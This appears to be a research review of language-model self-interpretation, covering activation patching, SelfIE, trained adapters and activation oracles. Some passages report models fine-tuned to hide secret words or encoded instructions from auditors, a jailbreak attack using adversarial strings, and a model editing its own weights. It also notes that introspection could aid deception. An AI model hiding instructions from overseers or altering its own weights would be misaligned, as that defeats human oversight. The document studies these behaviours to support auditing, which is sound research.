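# Whether language models can interpret their own activations and weights

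## What a language model can reach of its own activations and weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training sets, and they determine what the network computes. Its activations, also called hidden states, are the vectors (ordered lists of numbers) that the network computes for each piece of text while it runs. Interpretability researchers study both to find out how a network arrives at its output. In self-interpretation, the model itself, or a copy of it, describes those numbers in words.

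The question is interesting partly because a model that gave true accounts of its own states would be easier to check, although Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, adds that the same ability might help a model deceive. Interest also comes from the older idea of a machine that rewrites itself. In 1947 Alan Turing spoke of "letting the machine alter its own instructions", which Fan, He and colleagues (2026) quote at the head of *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a program that would read its own source code, understand why it worked, rewrite it to work better, and then let the improved version do the same.

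That picture assumed code that a person had written, with named parts and a reason for each. What a language model has learned is instead stored in its weights, which no programmer chose and which carry no labels. The program that runs the model is short and generic, and would run equally well with random numbers in place of the trained weights. Even so, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and edit the weights of other networks. Later that month, Fan and colleagues reported that an open model with 27 billion weights had edited its own. How either model could access the weights depends on how this type of network runs.

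### From tokens to a prediction

A forward pass is one run of the network from its input to its prediction of the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Software first cuts the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each in a table called the embedding matrix. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, this vector has 1,024 entries, according to Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*. It is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, and each makes two additions to the vector x of every token:

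x ← x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the vector of each token up to and including the current one by two other matrices to get a "key" and a "value". The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of its value that goes into the sum:

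Attention at token t = W_O · Σ a_tj · (W_V x_j), where the shares a_tj are the softmax over j ≤ t of (W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_j) / √m

Here m is the length of a key, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. It multiplies x by a matrix W_in, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix W_out, which gives W_out · σ(W_in x). Both formulas leave out some rescaling. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

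Some real models depart from this standard design. *Self-WSP* (2026) notes that three of every four layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens instead of a separate entry for each one. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, feeding the output of each round into the next. Raschka, who writes on model architectures, discusses rumours that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. The account below of how information can flow through a model applies to the standard design.

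### Why the weights are not an input

Every W in these formulas is a block of weights. The network is usually written as a function f(θ; x), where θ is all the weights and x is the text. After multiplying by a block of weights, the network passes on only the product. A later layer receives y = Wx, already summed into the residual stream with everything else, but not W itself. One such product would not be enough to determine W anyway, because a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has more than a million unknown entries and one pair of x and y gives only 1,024 equations.

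Networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping the first hidden unit in an MLP with another, by exchanging their rows in the first matrix and their columns in the second, changes the list of weights but not the output for any input. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes this as f(ρ(θ); x) = f(θ; x), where ρ is the swap, and lists several other changes with the same property. If we ask both versions of the network to recite the first row of the first matrix, they give any particular answer with the same probability, and unless the two swapped rows are equal, that answer is wrong for at least one version. Later layers cannot correct the error because they receive the same input from the MLP in both versions.

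The weights still influence what a model reports about itself, because they shape every activation and so every word. Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* starts by observing that the weights and architecture together fully specify a network's behaviour on all possible inputs. But a model cannot look up a particular weight when a user asks for it, even though it uses its weights constantly. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) ran an open model of 27 billion weights from a 17-gigabyte file on a laptop. The model described some weights of a small game-playing network because Willison's prompt contained them as text. Its own weights were in the 17-gigabyte file, and running the model does not turn any of that file into tokens.

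### Three channels

Information about a model's internal state can reach its words in three ways. The most direct is through the computation itself. The activation at layer 10 feeds layer 11 of the same token and, through attention, layer 11 of every later token, so a model answering a question at the end of a long conversation can still use activations from the beginning. Activations feed only later layers, so layer 20 never feeds layer 10, at the same token or at a later one, and the activation at the last layer affects later computation only through the single token that the software draws from it. The later layers also receive only a vector, and they need a further mechanism to turn it into a true sentence such as "the previous line brought up the sea". Ordinary training on text does not obviously reward building one.

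The model's own earlier output is a second channel, since every token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while 1,024 numbers stored at 16 bits each take up 16,384 bits, but a long answer can still carry a lot of information. Lindsey gives the example of a model that someone has steered into an obsession with one topic and that recognises the obsession after a few sentences of its own text. This inference may well be correct and useful, but anyone else who reads the transcript can make it too.

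The remaining channel is outside tools, which copy numbers from the network into its input, with or without turning them into text. *What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) explains that a model that accepts images normally receives them as vectors in the same space as its token embeddings, and can receive other vectors the same way. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a system that uses this method to read weights. It splits the rows of a small network's matrices into groups of eight numbers, maps each group to a vector of length 2,048, and feeds the vectors to a language model along with a question. The language model needed special training before it could use the vectors.

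A language model needs no special training to read printed numbers, and most of the November 2026 work began with them. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, pasted about 125,000 weights into a prompt as plain text and did not let the model use code. For larger networks, researchers let the model write programs instead. According to Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the raw numbers directly for networks of up to 172,000 weights, but Astra used Python for a network of 7.2 million.

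When a model examines activations or weights through code, it mostly sees a summary of them. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives the model a tool that runs a network and saves the residual stream from the layers the model requests to files. The model can analyse the files with code, but the sandbox cuts printed output at 10,000 characters, enough for about 1,500 numbers at three decimals. Fan and colleagues gave their 27-billion-weight model a Python session, in which it printed the ratio between the largest and the typical entry of many matrices. In *Self-WSP*, the system computed the summaries beforehand, so the editing model did not choose them. Whether a model finds anything this way therefore depends on which summaries are computed, and any other model with the same files could compute them too.

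### The sizes involved

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens that a model can process at once. Kundu measured how many tokens printed weights take up for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A network of 13,586 weights took 62,900 tokens at three decimals (4.6 per weight) and 35,800 as whole numbers with a common scale (2.6 per weight). Four tokens per number is a reasonable round figure, and a million tokens is a realistic context window. *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*, a newsletter issue from DeepLearning.AI, lists an open model with 120 billion weights that accepts that much text.

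| What is printed | Numbers | Tokens, at four per number | Million-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One activation of Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1,024 | about 4,100 | 0.004 |
| One token's activations after all 24 layers | 24,576 | about 98,000 | 0.1 |
| A game-playing network that Astra read | 17,253 | about 69,000 | 0.07 |
| An image classifier in Ahmed's tests | about 125,000 | about 500,000 | 0.5 |
| All weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B | 752,393,024 | about 3 billion | 3,000 |
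| All weights of a 27-billion-weight model | 27 billion | about 108 billion | 108,000 |
| All weights of the 120-billion-weight model | 120 billion | about 480 billion | 480,000 |

The weights of a model of useful size are therefore at least thousands of times too large to fit in its own prompt. Even at eight weights per input vector, the rate in *Weight Oracles*, 27 billion weights fill more than 3,000 context windows. A model can also struggle to read a network that does fit. Willison had to raise a default limit of 8,192 tokens before the laptop model could accept the prompt, and it then produced 43,506 tokens of reasoning about one small game network. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra without tools read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse at 3,457.

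A single activation is small enough to include in a model's prompt. Printing it takes about as many tokens as a few pages of text, and it can also be supplied as a vector in place of one token, because it has exactly the length of a token embedding. A complete record of a model's activations is not feasible, because printing the activations of a single token takes about 98,000 tokens, and each of those produces 24 new activations once it is in the prompt. Any account of a model's inner state therefore has to select a small part of it.

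### What "itself" can mean

"A model interprets itself" can describe three situations, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others. In the strictest, as in Lindsey's experiments, the same forward passes produce both the report and the activations it describes. This is the only situation in which an internal state can influence the report without leaving the network.

A looser case is a copy with the same weights. Someone records an activation in one run and gives it to another run of the same model, or stores the weights in a file that the model can open. Fan and colleagues state that the weights of the model doing the editing never change during a session, and that the edit affects only the test runs the model requests. Unlike an arbitrary reader, a copy has layers built to work with these vectors, but it has no memory of the run that produced them.

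A fine-tuned copy is the same model only in an even looser sense, because fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, changes the weights. Researchers train explainer models to take activations as input and describe them or answer questions about them. An explainer often starts as a copy of the model under study, but its training may teach it things about activations that the original cannot express, so its success does not show that the original could do the same. In one experiment by Fan and colleagues, the copy differed because they had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise, and they had the intact model repair the damage. Whether the intact model was repairing itself or a similar but separate model is partly a matter of taste.

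Access to a model's activations and weights also depends on the provider. The user of a hosted model sends text to a company's servers and gets text back. Ahmed, who tested Claude Opus 5.5 this way, describes it as a proprietary service that can change from version to version, and Kundu received only a summary of the model's written reasoning. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, could record and alter the activations of Claude models. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so outside researchers who want a model to work on its own weights use the Qwen family. Takehi and colleagues, at MIT, could show GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B but not those of GPT-6 Astra itself.

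### Terms, and a test for reports

Steering vectors are one of three common tools in this research. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that represents a concept, and adding it to the residual stream pushes the model toward that concept. Lindsey made one for capital letters by recording a model's activations on a text in all caps and subtracting its activations on a control text.

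A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature and tends to stand for a single concept. Such dictionaries hold millions of features, too many for people to inspect by hand. This is one reason Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, would like language models to inspect them.

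A LoRA adapter is a small change to a model's weights, trained while the original weights stay fixed. It adds the product BA to a weight matrix W, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and an inner width of 8, the adapter has 16,384 numbers, compared with 1,048,576 in the full matrix.

Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about inner life, so they can produce fluent statements about their own states whether or not those statements match anything inside them. A report therefore counts as interpretation only if the internal state it describes caused it and it is true. Lindsey calls these conditions grounding and accuracy, and either can hold without the other. A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is correct, but it learned that description in training rather than by inspecting its architecture.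 A plausible report that was not caused by the state it describes is a confabulation, even if it happens to be true.

An experimenter can check whether a state causes a model's report by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. For activations, the experimenter adds or replaces a vector during a forward pass. For printed weights, Ahmed and the group around Goworek shuffled the numbers and asked the same question again. Checking whether the report is true is harder, because someone must know independently what the state represents. That is easy when the experimenter inserted the concept, but often impossible when the activation arose on its own.

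Lindsey sets two further conditions for introspective awareness. The state must influence the answer inside the network, not through text the model has already written, and the model must register the state before naming it. Suppose someone stimulates a network so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The answer "I am thinking about love" is true, and the state caused it, but the model may have begun the sentence in the usual way and filled the last slot with whatever word was most active. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought at all, since a push toward the word "love" does not by itself produce a "yes".

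## Patching an activation into the model's own prompt

If an activation replaces a word in a prompt that asks what the word means, the model's answer may describe the activation. Researchers had mostly used patching to find out which activations matter for a given answer, but in early 2024 two groups used it to get descriptions, without training anything. Trained methods have since surpassed theirs, though most still patch an activation into a prompt.

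### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe the operation with two forward passes. The source pass supplies an activation, and the target pass turns it into text:

1. Run a model M on a source prompt S, and save the activation h at token i and layer ℓ.
2. Apply a mapping f to h. The simplest choice is f(h) = h, which leaves the vector as it is.
3. Run a model M*, usually the same one, on a target prompt T up to layer ℓ*.
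4. Replace the activation at token i* with f(h), then let the model finish the pass and generate text.

In symbols, with a bar for the target pass, the replacement is

h̄(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

In one example, the experimenters give Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, the source prompt "Diana, Princess of Wales" and save the activation from the last token of the name. The target prompt lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with the letter "x". The natural continuation is a description of x, but the experimenters replace x's activation with the saved one at the same layer. With the activation from layer 1 or 2, the model writes "Country in the United Kingdom", which fits Wales. At layer 4 it describes a title held by queens, whether they reign or are married to a king. At layer 5 it describes the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and at layer 6 it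 names Diana and gives her dates. The descriptions track how attention brings in the earlier words of the name over several layers.

The vector at layer 6 may identify Diana without containing her dates. The later layers of the target pass can then recall the dates as they would for any mention of her name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals what the model can decode from a vector, which may be more than the vector stores. The target prompt contains none of the source text, so the model can't draw on that text except through the vector.

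Several older methods turn out to be particular settings of these variables. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats an activation from a middle layer as if it had come from the last one. In the notation above, ℓ* is the last layer and f(h) = h. The only step left is to multiply by the output matrix W_U and apply softmax:

p = softmax(W_U h)

No attention step follows a patch into the last layer, so the target prompt doesn't affect the result, which is a list of likely next tokens rather than a sentence. The tuned lens uses the same target layer but first applies a mapping f(h) = Ah + b, learned separately for each source layer to predict the last layer's activation. Attention knockout, which blocks part of the computation to see how the output changes, also fits the scheme, with f(h) = 0.

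Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested how early a model settles on its next token. Their target prompt was a list of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, which encourages the model to repeat whatever token comes next. In four models, patching activations into this prompt outperformed both lenses from layer 10 upward, by up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. No method did well below layer 10.

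They also tried to extract facts from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For example, they patched the activation from the last token of "United States" into the prompt "The largest city in x". They compared patching with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Patching was significantly more accurate on six of twelve tasks and significantly less accurate on one. For naming a company's chief executive, patching scored 48% and the probe scored 5%. However, the comparison favoured patching, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of target layer, and six of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training the probe.

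### SelfIE

Chat models can summarise a passage, so Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, asked them to summarise an activation inserted in its place. The prompt has five copies of a placeholder token, followed by the opening of a reply: "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At layer 3 of Llama 2 70B, *SelfIE* overwrites all five placeholders with the activation, whichever layer it came from, and repeats this in every forward pass while the model writes its description. Chen and colleagues reasoned that an activation from one layer should make sense at another because all layers add to the same residual stream. In their tests, inserting the activation before layer 20 generally worked better than inserting it later, possibly because later insertion leaves too few layers to carry the information to the output.

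A model that has begun a sentence will continue it whether or not the activation supports the rest. Suppose the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may stand for the mountain only, since the rest is easy to guess from the first two words. Chen and colleagues therefore score each token t_i of the description by how much the activation raises its probability:

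relevancy(t_i) = P(t_i | prompt, earlier tokens, activation inserted) − P(t_i | prompt, earlier tokens)

This causal test helps separate interpretation from confabulation for each word of the description, but it does not check whether the description is true. To check that, Chen and colleagues used TextWorld, which generates text-based games in which the state of every object is known. They took the activation at the last mention of an object and asked the model to choose between two statements about the object's state. The model chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, about as well as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would give 50%, so the method recovered information about the objects' states, though not very reliably.

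Chen and colleagues then used the descriptions to decide what to edit. Their method, Supervised Control, starts with a layer whose output has an unwanted description and another activation that has the description they want. Gradient descent then changes the layer's weights to reduce the squared distance between its output and that activation. Eight updates of about ten seconds each made the model treat a Molotov cocktail as a drink, even in questions that mentioned it only indirectly. In another experiment, a prompt told the model to value humans more than aliens, and it did so in all 100 test scenarios. After an edit to layer 6, it valued the two equally in 96 of them. When they made the same kind of edit with randomly chosen activations, 95% of the answers still put humans first, so the descriptions had helped them find the right activations.

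Their Reinforcement Control needs no target activation. Llama judges whether each description mentions something harmful, and training pushes the layer away from activations with harmful descriptions. Chen and colleagues trained on a single question, about building a Molotov cocktail. On 388 other harmful requests, an attack that added an adversarial string to the prompt then succeeded 4% of the time, down from 89%. The edited model still correctly answered 96% of the factual questions it had got right before. In both methods, the descriptions guided the edit, but gradient descent, rather than the model itself, determined how the weights changed.

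### Where untrained patching breaks

Results depend heavily on the choice of source and target layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues got the best results when both were in the first half of the network. Late source layers did worse, probably because activations there have shifted toward predicting the next token. Late target layers are also a problem because the tokens that follow can still attend to the original placeholder in the layers below the patch. When they decoded "Paris Hilton" from Vicuna 13B, the model described a type of pasta, then the hotel chain, then the person over layers 1 to 6. From layer 7 onward, it described x as a placeholder for a variable.

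Searching for the layers that produce the correct answer requires knowing that answer, so a user who doesn't know it has to pick the layers in advance. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) repeated six of the fact-extraction tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. Patchscopes averaged 38% accuracy under the usual rule, which accepts a correct answer from any target layer. When they always patched from layer 15 into the first layer, accuracy ranged from 4% to 22% across tasks. The same model scored 64% when given the source text and the question directly.

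The length of the inserted vector, which researchers call its scale, matters just as much. An activation from real text already has a length, but a sparse autoencoder feature is only a direction, so the experimenter has to choose a scale. *Self-explaining SAE features*, a 2024 post from the MATS research training programme, tested this mainly on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. The researchers asked the model for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced the activation for X at layer 2 with a feature's direction multiplied by a scale between 0 and 200. The model gave contradictory explanations at low scales and vague ones at high scales, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The useful range in between differed from feature to feature.

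They looked for metrics that could identify a good scale automatically. One was the similarity between the feature and a later activation at the end of the prompt, which should be high if the model has picked up the signal. Another was the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are and often dipped near the best scale. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, but it did not catch every failure. The model failed to explain one feature, which the post labels "Sara"/"trace", even though its similarity was high.

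Some features have little meaning to describe. One responds to words that begin with "Char", and the model explained it as a gift, apparently from "charity", or as something pleasant or charming. A reader could not work out the pattern from those answers. Asking the model to repeat X four times helped somewhat.

Despite these problems, the method was competitive with the labels available at the time, which GPT-3.5 had written from a few texts that activated each feature. The researchers checked by hand 100 features for which an automatic judge had found that the model's explanation and the GPT-3.5 label disagreed. On a lenient reading, only the model's explanation was right for 33 features, and only the GPT-3.5 label was right for 9. On a strict reading, the counts were 20 and 21.

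A wrong explanation usually reads as well as a right one. For a Llama feature that responds to event-handling code, prompting without any training produced dictionary-like definitions of "a small hill or mound of earth" at scale 1, a kind of alarm at scale 2 and a formal meeting at scale 3. A normal activation is a sum of many features, so a single feature is an unusual input, and even a normal activation from layer 19 is out of place among token embeddings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the general risk as pushing the model's activations outside their range in training. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compared SelfIE and Patchscopes with trained systems at answering questions about activations, and both did much worse, especially on questions that required a specific fact.

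### Training only the mapping

One remedy is to fine-tune the model that interprets the activation, but then it is no longer quite the model under study. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie et al., 2026) keeps all the model's weights fixed and trains only the mapping f, which the paper calls an adapter. The adapter's output replaces the embedding of a placeholder token in the question "What is the meaning of 'X'?" Training adjusts f so that the frozen model assigns high probability to the correct description.

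This needs pairs of vectors and labels, which interpretability research has already produced in large numbers. Pepper and colleagues used two kinds. The first was tens of thousands of sparse autoencoder features, each labeled by a language model. For the second, they ran prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, saved the activation at layer 19 and subtracted the average over all topics, which is close to how steering vectors are made. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 17 descriptions of each topic, for roughly $300 in total.

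To test a feature's label, Pepper and colleagues had the model write short conversations that fit the label and measured how often the feature became active. On Llama 3.3 70B, the adapter's descriptions activated the feature in 70% of the conversations, compared with 50% for labels of the kind it had trained on. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, gave 71% and 63%. Each method keeps the best of six attempts, so a lucky score can inflate the result. The revised version therefore uses one set of scores to pick the best attempt and reports a separate set. The label plus five paraphrases, a fairer comparison than six copies of one label, reached 60%. Untrained patching reached 48%, almost as much as the original labels, because it could also keep the best of six scales. On the 8-billion-weight Llama, the adapter's lead over the label plus paraphrases was smaller, at 59% to 56%.

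An adapter can beat the labels it learned from, just as a line fitted through noisy points can be closer to the truth than most of the points. The feature for event-handling code had the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 50 other features shared and which activated it only 2% of the time. The adapter had not seen this feature in training, and it wrote "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", which scored 100%. Pepper and colleagues chose this example because it is striking. In the 8-billion-weight model, 30 of 4,541 test features went from no hits to a perfect score.

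For the Wikipedia topics, a description counted as a success if it was closer in meaning to the right topic than to any other, as measured by a separate model. The adapter succeeded on 94% of the topics it had not trained on, while untrained patching succeeded on 1%. These figures again allow six attempts. With one attempt at a fixed scale, which is closer to what a user could do, the figures were 83% and 0.04%.

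### What the adapter learns

Pepper and colleagues compared adapters of different sizes on sparse autoencoder features from Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. In the table, α is a single number, b is a vector (the "bias") and W is a full matrix. The loss is lower when the model gives the correct labels a higher probability.

| Mapping f(h) | Trained numbers | Loss on unseen features |
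|---|---|---|
| h (no training) | 0 | 4.83 |
| αh | 1 | 4.54 |
| αh + b | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| αh + b, plus a low-rank term | about 528,000 | 1.62 |
| Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

Adding the bias b lowers the loss by 2.75, which is the 85% of the best adapter's total improvement (about 3.2) that the paper attributes to the bias. The full matrix does worse than the low-rank version because it memorises the features it trained on, where its loss is 0.64. It does well on the Wikipedia vectors because more than 90% of their variation lies in about 200 dimensions, which leaves much less room for memorising.

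The bias is the same for every input, so it cannot contain information about a particular activation, but it can learn what a typical label looks like. When Pepper and colleagues fed in a vector of zeros, which leaves only the bias b, the adapter trained on Wikipedia topics produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". One trained on sparse autoencoder features produced a description of the assistant providing a list of options. In another test, they put all the training labels in capital letters. At a small scale, where the bias dominates, every description was in capitals, and at the largest scale only 1.4% were. The best descriptions from this adapter were about as accurate as those from the normal one.

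Most of the improvement in the loss therefore comes from learning what kind of answer to give. The descriptions can still be informative, because the loss counts every word of a label, including the predictable ones. The adapter αh + b identified 79% of the Wikipedia topics with six attempts. With the bias alone, the model would give the same range of answers for every topic and would almost never find the right one among thousands. The only other trained parameter is α, which scales all directions equally, so whatever distinguishes one topic from another must come from the activation, and the frozen model must already be able to interpret it. This suggests that Llama had much of the ability before the adapter was trained, and that the untrained prompt failed to elicit it.

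The case is weaker for other models. The same small adapter identified 47% of the topics on Gemma 2 9B and 8% on Qwen 2.5 7B, while a full matrix identified 81% on Gemma and 53% on Qwen. For Qwen in particular, the mapping seems to do much translation that the model cannot do alone.

The Russian composer answer was specific and fluent even though there was no internal state to describe. A real activation with only a weak signal may get a similar default answer, and to notice this the user would need a further test, such as checking whether text that fits the description activates the feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) avoids teaching the mapping a label style by training it on ordinary unlabeled text. It runs the same text through two frozen models and fits Wx + b so that an activation x from one matches the corresponding activation y in the other. However, a different model then interprets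 the activation, so this is no longer self-interpretation.

### Unspoken steps and larger models

The experiment most relevant to reading a model's reasoning used questions with an unstated middle step. Llama 3.1 8B completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", and Plato appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Pepper and colleagues chose 500 such questions that the model could answer without writing out any reasoning. They asked the model to describe its activations at every layer and at many token positions. With the adapter, at least one description named the unstated person or thing in 91% of the questions, compared with 56% without training.

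However, each question produced thousands of descriptions, and one mention of the name was enough to count as a success. Even among the questions where both methods succeeded, only 4.3% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name, compared with 0.4% without training. Someone who did not already know to look for Plato would have to pick the name out of all these descriptions. The difficulty with Diana's dates also applies here. An activation that represents only *The Republic* could lead the target pass to write "Plato" because the model knows who wrote the book, even if the original pass never computed the name.

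Linear probes provide some evidence against that explanation. Pepper and colleagues trained one for each layer, and together the probes found the missing name in 86% of the questions. A linear probe can add little knowledge, so the information was probably already in the activations in many cases. But the probes pick the closest match by meaning, and a book and its author are close in meaning, so the result is not conclusive. A stricter test would be to change the supposed middle step during the original pass and check whether the answer changes too.

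Self-interpretation also improved with model size. Pepper and colleagues trained full-matrix adapters on Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights. Larger models know more about most topics, so they compared each adapter's score with the model's score on a version of the game Taboo, in which it describes a topic in ordinary text without naming it. The adapters scored below Taboo at every size, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Untrained patching hardly worked at any size, with the right topic among the 100 closest matches less than 2% of the time. Part of the trend may come from the adapters, because a wider model gets a larger matrix. The 14- and 32-billion-weight models have the same width, so their adapters are the same size. Using only the best layer of each, the larger model scored 32% and the smaller one 40%. Averaged over the middle half of the layers, the larger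 model did better.

Pepper and colleagues also trained a small LoRA adapter, which changes the reader's weights, on the same data. This did little to improve how well the reader named what a single vector stands for. The adapted model identified 82% of the Wikipedia topics, compared with 83% for the frozen model, and scored 62% on sparse autoencoder features, compared with 59%.

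## Training a copy of the model to explain activations

Patching gives a model unfamiliar input. Researchers can train a copy of the model to handle this input by fine-tuning it on activations paired with questions, much as developers teach a language model to accept images. The hard part is finding activations for which someone already knows the right answers.

### LatentQA

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, planted the answers themselves. They gave a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by a user's message, and saved the activations. A typical question about these activations is "What is the assistant's tone?" According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a proprietary language model wrote the instructions, the questions and the answers. The explainer model starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives an activation h and a question q,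 and fine-tuning makes the correct answer a more probable by minimising

loss = −log P(a | q, h)

Some activations came from the instruction itself and others only from the text after it. A message asking for a dinner recipe does not mention pirates, so its activations can reveal an instruction about pirates only if attention carried that information there. In both cases, the answer is in the text that the model read, so an explainer could learn to reconstruct the text from the activations and use it to answer. To rule out this strategy, called text inversion, researchers need questions whose answers are not in the text.

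### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a more general explainer, which they call an activation oracle, and tested it on such questions. The oracle's prompt names the layer that the activations came from, followed by one placeholder per activation and then the question. At layer 1, the system adds each activation v to the vector h already at its placeholder:

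h ← h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The added vector always has the same length as h, which removes the need to search for a scale, a step that untrained patching required. Pan and colleagues had replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing h at layer 1, the activations grew 100,000-fold during training.

They trained on a million examples of three types:

| Type | Examples | Task |
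|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the words before or after the activations |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no, for example to "Is this statement true?" |
| System prompts | 64,000 | Answer Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions |

Context prediction needs no labels because any text supplies the neighbouring words. For the open models, training updated only a LoRA adapter and took about 10 hours on one GPU for Qwen3-8B.

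The main tests were auditing tasks, in which a fine-tuned model hides something and the investigator has to find it. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, never from fine-tuned ones. In the Taboo task, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It also did best at identifying the gender a model assumed its user to have. In a third task, Llama 3.3 70B follows an encoded instruction that it will not reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time and the best earlier interpretability method 52%, but both did worse than a text-only method that had the model complete an opening such as "The secret is".

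The fourth task used six models fine-tuned on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle described the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, and an auditing agent used the descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning had taught. The agent scored about 2 out of 5, as it did with an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the agent named the topic without noticing that the advice was bad. Only one of the six models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at a notable rate (18%), so there was little misalignment to find beyond the bad advice itself. These results are weaker evidence than the phrase "uncovering misalignment" suggests.

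Karvonen and colleagues also recreated a test that Li and colleagues had designed to rule out text inversion. They fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave them only "My name is" and a name, a text that doesn't include facts such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models gave the right answer about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The fine-tuned open models themselves answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly but scored near chance on yes-or-no versions, so their activations at the name may not have contained the facts in a usable form.

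More varied training data helped. Training on all three types of data gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within error of the best in the other two. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen oracles on 400,000 examples each. The one trained partly on context prediction did better on most measures, even though it saw fewer question-and-answer examples. Training on the full million examples gave better results still.

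### Text inversion and prior knowledge

In 2026, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reported much worse results for the released Qwen3 oracles. Their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and became confidently false when pressed for specifics. Many of the apparent successes could be text inversion, which context prediction directly rewards. Others could come from the oracle's prior knowledge, since it is itself a capable language model. This knowledge dominated its answers to questions about topics that Chinese models censor.

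On three tasks where text inversion could not help, the oracles did no better than chance, or barely better:

- When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem.
- Some models had changed their answer to suit the user, without mentioning the user in their reasoning. The oracle could not reliably distinguish these cases from honest ones.
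- When a logic puzzle lacked a key fact, the oracle could not identify what the model was confused about.

The oracles were better at explaining why a model abandons a line of reasoning. But after the experimenters edited the earlier reasoning, their correct answers mostly repeated keywords from nearby text. The oracles did detect a weak steering vector before it changed the model's writing, which text inversion does not easily explain. The experimenters recommend that every future evaluation also ask the oracle the same questions without activations.

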